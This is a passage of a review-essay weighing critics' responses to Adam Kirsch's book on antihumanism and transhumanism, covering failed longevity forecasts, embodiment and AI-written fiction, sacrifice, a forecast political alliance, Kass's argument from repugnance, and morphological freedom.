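### Missed dates and religious hopes

Kirsch's main complaint about transhumanists is that they overpromise. In 2005 Kurzweil was taking 250 supplements a day and having several intravenous treatments a week, hoping to stay alive until technologies to reverse ageing arrived "in the second decade of this century". They did not arrive in that decade. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, wrote in 2009 that medical robots small enough to work inside cells might arrive "perhaps during the 2020s". Kirsch thinks this now looks unlikely too, though the decade has three years left. In 2008 the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey said that the first person who would live to 1,000 had already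 been born, a claim that nobody can disprove for centuries.

Bostrom himself has made fun of the habit. He observed that people who predict radical change like to place it two decades away, close enough to get attention but far enough off for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible.

Kirsch partly defends the transhumanists, saying that they extrapolate from real developments such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nolen Gertz objects in Commonweal that this leaves two large assumptions unexamined: that technology will keep advancing as it has in the past, and that being replaced would save us. CRISPR supports neither assumption, because editing a gene does not show that anyone can copy a brain, and the existence of a cleverer being does not save a person who dies of old age.

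Gertz is less fair when he suggests that Kirsch is simply helping the transhumanists' case. Kirsch remarks, in a line Rubin quotes, that they are "used to treating hypothetical technologies as inevitable". This is very close to Gertz's first objection, though Kirsch doesn't follow it up.

He is more interested in the religious form of their hopes. Kurzweil predicts that even "dumb" matter will become intelligent, and calls this "the ultimate destiny of the universe". Kirsch points out that scientific materialists don't usually talk about destiny. He compares the idea to the Hindu belief that the individual soul is identical with the world-spirit, and thinks Bostrom's calculations make a religious project look like engineering. The comparison with religion was still in use in November 2026, when NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) introduced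 a new book by Roose, a journalist, about the executives behind the technology, who have been fighting for a decade or more over whether it could escape human control.

A hope that resembles a religious one can still come true. People prayed for protection from smallpox long before there was a vaccine. The resemblance is a reason to suspect wishful thinking, particularly in someone like Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough to benefit. But only experiments can show whether brain scanning works.

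### Bodies, experience and writing

David E. Cooper thinks Kirsch is too quick to accept that minds are systems for processing information. In Cooper's view, our thoughts, moods and feelings come from dealing with the world through a body, and we cannot imagine them without one. Hunger, for example, is more than having the information that one's stomach is empty. If Cooper is right, a program with no body would not have a mind like ours, however much information it processed.

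Transhumanists could reply that they would give the program a body, either a robot or a simulated one in a virtual world. An uploaded brain would also keep everything it had learned while it had arms and legs. This would answer part of the objection, but it would also mean that a mind is much harder to move than Kurzweil suggests, because the computer would have to reproduce a body and its surroundings as well as a pattern of neurons.

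O'Connell objects that only someone who thinks of human beings as calculators or workers could believe that AI will make them obsolete. A typewriter can become obsolete because it exists to do a job, but people don't exist for that purpose. This argument about what makes people valuable is a good reply to anyone who says we should step aside for cleverer machines, but it doesn't address the possibility that machines will push us aside anyway.

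Kirsch (2026) came much closer to Cooper's position in *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, which The Atlantic published in June. For the essay, he asked ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil, and it produced one about a city built around a clock whose keeper controls everything in it. Kirsch then asked for a more literary version and for one in the manner of Jane Austen. The style changed each time, but the moral lesson remained. When he asked simply for a story, ChatGPT wrote about a frog who solves a mystery by being a good listener.

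Kirsch attributes this to how language models work. They learn which words tend to go together, so they produce what readers already expect. Human writers, he says, can say things that nobody has said before because they can appeal to "something more fundamental than language", their experience of reality, which language models lack.

Part of the explanation is doubtful, because ChatGPT learned from a great deal of literature, which is full of stories without a moral. Its tendency to moralize may come more from the further training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no experience of style "from the inside". But if a chatbot only repeats familiar patterns, as he believes, its statements about its inner life are not evidence of anything.

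Tests of how well AI imitates authors have had mixed results. The Common Reader's *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* describes one in which two-thirds of a group of writers with graduate training preferred AI imitations of well-known authors to attempts by their own peers. They judged both the quality of the writing and its match to the author's style. The imitated authors were less impressed. Sigrid Nunez said of her imitation, "it's not me", and another author complained about Spanish slang that he had never heard anyone use. So AI can write well enough to please trained readers, which one would not expect from Kirsch's frog story. But the AI relied on originals by people who had lived the lives they wrote about.

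His explanation faces a harder test in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to certain questions. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof uses a completely new construction. An AI that learns from what people have said can evidently produce something new. Kirsch was writing about literature, though, and his conclusion may still hold there, because a program can check a proof line by line without any experience of life, but no such check exists for whether a novelist has described grief truthfully.

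Kirsch's latest book, *We Want to Believe*, came out in August 2026 and is about UFOs. He told Space.com in *'We Want to Believe' book explores the reality of UFOs* that it would be "really cool" if there were other minds in the universe. When Andrew Keen talked to him about the book in September, Keen suggested that the aliens had perhaps already arrived in the form of AI. Keen (2026), in *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?*, reports that Kirsch agreed, saying "We might have invented the aliens that we've been looking for" and describing AI as a kind of nonhuman mind that does not experience the world as we do.

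This is barely compatible with the June essay. A mind could be real and still lack the kind of experience that Kirsch thinks a great writer needs. But he also wrote in June that ChatGPT has no fixed self and no wants, and it is hard to see what would be left of a mind without them. He may have been thinking of future systems when he talked to Keen.

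## Whether the two movements belong together, and what humanists can answer

Kirsch treats antihumanists and transhumanists as one revolt because both expect and welcome the end of human dominance. He adds that both offer people without a religion an absolute moral purpose to serve through sacrifice. He concludes in The Atlantic that the two groups "may often find themselves on the same side" in future political struggles.

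The evidence for a shared expectation is weak, since David Benatar does not say that extinction is near and Toby Ord does not say when humanity will change into something else. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) goes further in defending transhumanism, saying that most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humans neither necessary nor desirable. In his view, Kirsch wrongly assumes that a new form of life must wipe out the old one. Bacteria still exist about two billion years after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards did well alongside mammals.

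The biology is right, but it shows only that coexistence is possible. Neanderthals lived much as our ancestors did, and they went extinct. Ćirković also defines transhumanism so broadly that it covers anyone who thinks people can rationally improve the human condition, which would include most doctors. It wouldn't be surprising if most people in such a large group didn't want human extinction. Kirsch means a narrower group, but he often writes as if it were the whole movement.

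On whether the end would be right, Cooper thinks the two groups judge humanity differently. Antihumanists consider people greedy and selfish. Transhumanists need not think so, and they tend to see humanity as immature, much as Kant saw people before the Enlightenment. Ord's statement that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight" supports Cooper. Cooper adds that if people were as bad as antihumanists say, nobody should trust them to design their successors.

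The difference matters because immaturity is a reason to help someone grow up, not to get rid of them. But Cooper's point applies better to Ord, who hopes that humanity will be transformed, than to people who want AI to take over. The latter may not think humans are wicked, but they still expect something else to take our place.

### Sacrifice

Kirsch's most original claim is that both movements appeal to people through sacrifice. He told Templeton Ideas, the Templeton Foundation's magazine, that people create value by showing how much they are willing to give up. Religious people have always known this. But science gives no reason why humans should exist, and Kirsch thinks many people find that almost impossible to live with. The revolt gives them a reason without bringing in God because, as he puts it, "we give our life meaning by giving it up."

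In *The American Scholar*, Kirsch gives the example of a character in *The Overstory* who drinks poison for the sake of the trees. He says transhumanists regard the replacement of humanity by a more capable species as a "similarly worthy sacrifice".

This may explain why some people find extinction attractive, but it doesn't justify extinction. Someone who sacrifices a lot for a cause shows that she values it, but she may still be wrong about its worth.

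It is also a poor description of transhumanism, because transhumanists would not give much up in the future they hope for. Charles Rubin points out in The New Atlantis that Ray Kurzweil promises immortality, a choice of virtual worlds and sexual pleasures that nobody has yet experienced. Kirsch's own quotations support Rubin. In one, Nick Bostrom imagines a posthuman who celebrates a 170th birthday, feels stronger than ever and finds that "each day is a joy".

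AI succession would involve a real loss, but mostly for people who had not agreed to it. An engineer who builds a machine to replace everyone is sacrificing other people, unlike the character in the novel, who drinks the poison herself.

Antihumanism fits Kirsch's account better, especially Patricia MacCormack's version, which asks people to give up having children for the sake of other creatures. Randall also sees a difference in mood, with antihumanism driven by despair and disgust, and transhumanism by a mixture of fear and delight. He expects delight to be the greater threat to humanity, because the prospect of more fun is more likely than self-hatred to make people abandon their bodies.

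Rubin accepts that the movements are connected. In *The Green Crusade* (1994), he called the robots' world and the world of Sasquatch, the deep ecologists' ideal future being, "two sides of the same coin". Both movements hold that *Homo sapiens* doesn't have to survive. But they can agree on that and still want very different futures, one natural and the other technological. Ćirković thinks that humanism and transhumanism are much closer to each other than either is to antihumanism, and he is right as far as the value of reason and technology is concerned.

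### The forecast of an alliance

In a passage that Gilbert Meilaender quotes in Commonweal, Kirsch imagines the two groups converging on "an ideal of extinction", in which greedy humans would make way for wiser virtual beings who did less damage to the planet. Kirsch expects support from educated, secular people who think their rationality makes them better stewards of the Earth. Randall quotes him calling them the "natural constituency" for a new biopolitics, a politics concerned with the future of life.

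Kirsch gave WhoWhatWhy an example based on the Covid pandemic, which divided people who trusted scientific authority from those who didn't. If scientists came to recommend having fewer children, or none, he would expect an enormous backlash from people who distrust scientists or have religious reasons for wanting large families. He said such disputes could become central to politics in future generations.

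Energy is an obstacle to an alliance between the two movements. Nolen Gertz pointed out in Commonweal in 2023 that virtual beings need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that, by the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties were campaigning on utility bills that voters blamed on data centres. People who want more computers and people who want to protect their surroundings have opposite interests in such a dispute.

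The campaigns against data centres are weak evidence against Kirsch, however. People who are angry about their electricity bills are worried about human welfare, and most environmentalists who oppose a data centre are not antihumanists either, so we can infer very little from them about what MacCormack and Kurzweil would do. The campaigns do show that an alliance would need to explain where the virtual beings would get their power.

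Falling birth rates don't unite the two movements either. According to Do the Math's *8 billion will die* (2025), a blog post that looks forward to the gradual end of agriculture, about 70% of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement level. The population can therefore shrink without governments telling people to have fewer children and without anyone dying early. An antihumanist would welcome this. But Elon Musk, one of the best-known supporters of linking brains to computers, wrote in 2022 that low birth rates were a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming. Longtermists who count the trillions of lives that could exist in the future also have reason to worry about a population too small to keep civilization going.

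Some transhumanists may prefer a small population of highly educated people, as Kirsch suggests, especially if they expect most minds to live in computers. Ćirković is too confident when he calls the partnership "an alliance that cannot be", because groups with opposite aims often cooperate on one policy. But Kirsch has not shown that these two movements would often do so.

Gertz suggests a more plausible connection, in which the movements help each other without cooperating. If people despair of stopping climate change, investing in digital immortality may seem more sensible than paying to cut emissions. The data centres then use more energy, and people despair even more. Gertz offers no evidence that investors reason like this, but his version doesn't require Kurzweil and MacCormack to agree about anything.

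### Is revulsion a reason?

Many people's first response to transhumanism is disgust. Leon Kass, a molecular biologist and conservative bioethicist, defended this kind of response in a 1997 essay against human cloning. He argued that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His main example is incest. The genetic risks of inbreeding don't account for the horror most of us feel at it. Kass thought horror at cloning might also be a sign that cloning violates something we rightly value.

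Kirsch replies that interracial relationships and homosexuality once disgusted most people too. If people had kept deferring to that disgust, those prejudices would have survived. He concludes that with Kass's idea, "reason falls silent when it most needs to be heard."

Rubin says that Kirsch has misunderstood Kass, who never claimed that all repugnance was wise. For Kass, disgust is a reason to start thinking about a practice, and he thought at length about what was wrong with cloning. Econlib (2009) quotes a sentence from Kass that supports Rubin: "Revulsion is not an argument". Kass also admitted that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. Some of the practices that disgusted him also suggest reasons for the disgust. For example, creating an embryonic copy of oneself for spare organs treats one human life as a supply of parts for another.

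But Kass asked for more than reflection. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, quote him as saying that "the burden of moral argument must fall entirely on those" who dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. Under this rule, an interracial couple in the 1950s would have had to prove that their marriage was acceptable, while those who wanted to ban it could have relied on disgust. Kirsch is wrong to say that Kass silences reason, but Kirsch's examples are a good objection to giving disgust this advantage.

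Meilaender defends Kass differently. Following Aristotle, he argues that people can't reason well about ethics unless their upbringing has taught them to love what is good and feel repugnance at what is evil. This is plausible, but racists have also trained their children's emotions, so we still need reasons to decide which training was good.

Meilaender has a better argument, taken from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60, a mother of 35 and a daughter of 9 are at very different stages of life. If they all lived for another ten thousand years, the differences between them would almost vanish. Someone might gladly accept that for such a long life, but it is still a reason to value the present shape of human lives. A transhumanist can discuss it without sharing anyone's disgust.

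### Freedom and human nature

Transhumanists answer people like Kass by saying that nobody has to use the technology. In *Morphological Freedom*, an essay based on a 2001 talk, Anders Sandberg (2013) argues that people have a right to modify their bodies as they wish: "If I want to have green skin, it is my own problem." He starts from a view most liberals already accept, that a disabled person should be able to refuse surgery even if other people think her body needs correcting. He reasons that if she has the right to keep the body she wants, she should also have the right to obtain the body she wants, however strange it looks to others.

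Kirsch thinks people will come round to such changes, as they did to *in vitro* fertilization. The first "test tube baby", born in 1978, seemed sinister to many. By the time he wrote, about eight million people had been born this way, and insurers often paid for the treatment. He expects people to accept gene editing too, once it can reliably prevent disease.

Transhumanists also claim to be the heirs of humanism. They like to quote the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, whose *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1496) imagines God telling humanity that it alone has no fixed nature and may shape itself as it chooses. Max More, one of the founders of transhumanism, treats Pico as a forerunner. On this view, people who turn themselves into posthumans are doing the most human thing possible.

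Pico was writing about the soul, though. He thought that how people lived could sink them to the level of animals or raise them towards the angels, which is very different from replacing their brains. More also says that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance". Pico offers some support for the idea that we should be free to change ourselves, but none for the idea that something else should replace us.

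Kirsch thinks these arguments put humanists in a dilemma, because transhumanists appeal to values that humanists prize. If humanists call for a halt, Kirsch says, they are setting "an arbitrary limit to progress" and acting like reactionaries, but if they don't, they may lose the literature and the liberal society they care about.

The dilemma is real for an adult who wants green skin, because a humanist may dislike the result but would need a good reason to forbid it. It is much less serious for embryo editing and AI successors. A couple who edit an embryo's genes are changing someone else's body, and the child can't consent. A company that builds an AI to take over from humanity isn't exercising anyone's right to change themselves. Sandberg's argument for that right doesn't cover either case, so a humanist can defend the right and still want strict laws about embryos and AI.

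Even a voluntary enhancement can become hard to refuse. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, observes in Commonweal that it was easier to do without a mobile phone in the 2000s than it is to do without a smartphone now. If some people could use an implant to send their ideas straight to a computer, competitors who still typed would be under pressure to get one too. Humanists can object to that pressure in the name of freedom.

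Rubin makes a similar reply to Kirsch. He doubts that the revolt stands for freedom and reason, and points out that any plan to end humanity quickly enough to save the environment would leave little room for personal choice. Ćirković still thinks humanism is unstable. He asks whether humanists would ban advanced AI research, and how a free society would deal with a fanatic who had weapons of mass destruction. These are hard questions, but liberal countries already restrict who can own plutonium without giving up liberalism.

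### How the book ends

In his last chapter, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare", Kirsch turns for help to Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule, two Catholic critics of liberalism who don't share the humanist's love of abolishing boundaries and challenging authority. Kirsch thinks secular people can learn from them about self-limitation. A believer who gives up some power or freedom doesn't experience this only as a loss, because the sacrifice shows that he serves "something more important than himself".

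Rubin expected Kirsch to build a better humanism from this, in which people who knew when to stop could resist the transhumanists' ambitions and take better care of nature. Instead, Kirsch praises the revolt for its own kinds of self-limitation, in which he includes ending civilization, giving up children and replacing humans with machines. This stretches the term "self-limitation" too far. A species that dies out hasn't limited itself in the sense that someone who eats less meat has, because she is still there to do it again the next day.

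Kirsch says humanists have no obligation to welcome the posthuman future "with joy". In his closing sentence, he hopes that he and his readers will be spared "the bad luck" of belonging to the last generation, which will have to watch humans as we know them disappear.

Rubin calls this surrender. He accuses Kirsch of helping to spread the case for extinction and then hoping that other people will have to live with the consequences. He also argues that Kirsch is wrong to treat the death of the species like the death of a person. Individual mortality can make life more meaningful because each of us belongs to a chain of generations. People work for things they will never enjoy, such as a tree that takes a century to grow, because their descendants will benefit. If humanity planned to die out, much of that work would lose its point.

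Kirsch had already conceded much of this. He writes that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, "all the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd." That goes too far, since a doctor would still have good reason to treat a patient in pain. But it would make little sense to plant a slow-growing forest for future people or begin research that would take a century.

Rubin's argument is strongest against antihumanists who want no successors of any kind. They can answer that they are working for other species, but no animal will carry on a human project. Transhumanists have a better reply, because they expect posthumans to carry on from us. Ćirković quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that AIs would be "literally our descendants". Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much the AIs would inherit from us. A machine that continued our science and remembered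 our history might count as an heir in some sense, but one that used the planet for purposes we couldn't understand would not, even if we had built it.

Kirsch offers humanists very little to say in their own defence, and Rubin is right that he gives up too easily. But Kirsch has not "effectively joined" the other side, as Rubin claims, since his last sentence calls it bad luck to witness the end of humanity.

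### What other reviewers made of it

The reviewers disagree about where Kirsch ends up. Pasquale thinks he calls for a renewed defence of humanity. Meilaender, in the same symposium, thinks he suggests that humanists may have to accept, with sorrow, a world without people. The theologian John F. Haught says in Commonweal that Kirsch doesn't say whether our species can justify its presence. Haught's reading best fits Kirsch's stated neutrality, and Meilaender's comes closest to the mood of the ending. Kirsch cares about what humanism has produced, but he doesn't mount the defence that Pasquale attributes to him.

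Pasquale suggests challenging the claims companies make for AI. In 2023 he could point to chatbots that made up libellous claims and to a trick that beat the best Go program. A defence of humanity that relies on AI's failures gets weaker as AI improves, and AI has improved a great deal since. His advice to ask who profits when people call the technology inevitable has held up better.

Cooper finds the book quietist, meaning that it leans towards calm withdrawal rather than action. Kirsch's sympathy for Paul Kingsnorth and the absence of any call to arms support this reading. Kidd emphasizes a darker line near the end, where Kirsch writes that the revolt "casts doubt on the goodness of the human species and its whole history". Kidd finds this difficult to dispute. In a draft of the review, Kidd said that Kirsch "concludes misanthropically", but he left the adverb out of the published version.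 Kirsch is reporting a doubt that the revolt raises, and he may not fully share it. Even if he does, he can have a low opinion of human behaviour without wanting humans to disappear.

Mark O'Connell, in The New York Review of Books, regards the half of the book on transhumanism as a journalistic survey with almost nothing about capitalism. He argues that employers, rather than AI itself, make workers obsolete when they use AI to save money. Gertz makes a related complaint about the environmental half, arguing that blaming humanity for climate change lets the companies and governments most responsible avoid blame. Some scholars prefer the name "Capitalocene" for this reason.

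In The American Scholar, Kirsch lists billionaires who have funded life extension and space travel, including Musk, Peter Thiel and the founders of Google, but he doesn't ask what their companies stand to gain. Still, capitalism can't be the whole explanation, since Soviet planners destroyed most of the Aral Sea without it.

Oliver Wiseman, the most enthusiastic of these reviewers, says in the Washington Free Beacon that Kirsch is "utterly convincing" about the power of these beliefs to upend politics and culture. The evidence so far doesn't justify that much confidence. Wiseman also presents the climate activist Greta Thunberg as part of the revolt, but in a passage that Gertz quotes from the book, Kirsch contrasts her with the most committed antihumanists. He says her speeches are calls to action, which assume that people can still put things right.

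Kirsch does not seem to have answered his reviewers in print. The closest he came was a remark to Coda Story in the summer of 2023, just after several of the reviews appeared. He said that thinking about frightening futures was useful for its own sake, and might also make people "more willing to take action in the present". That doesn't sound like surrender, or even quietism, but he didn't say what action he had in mind.
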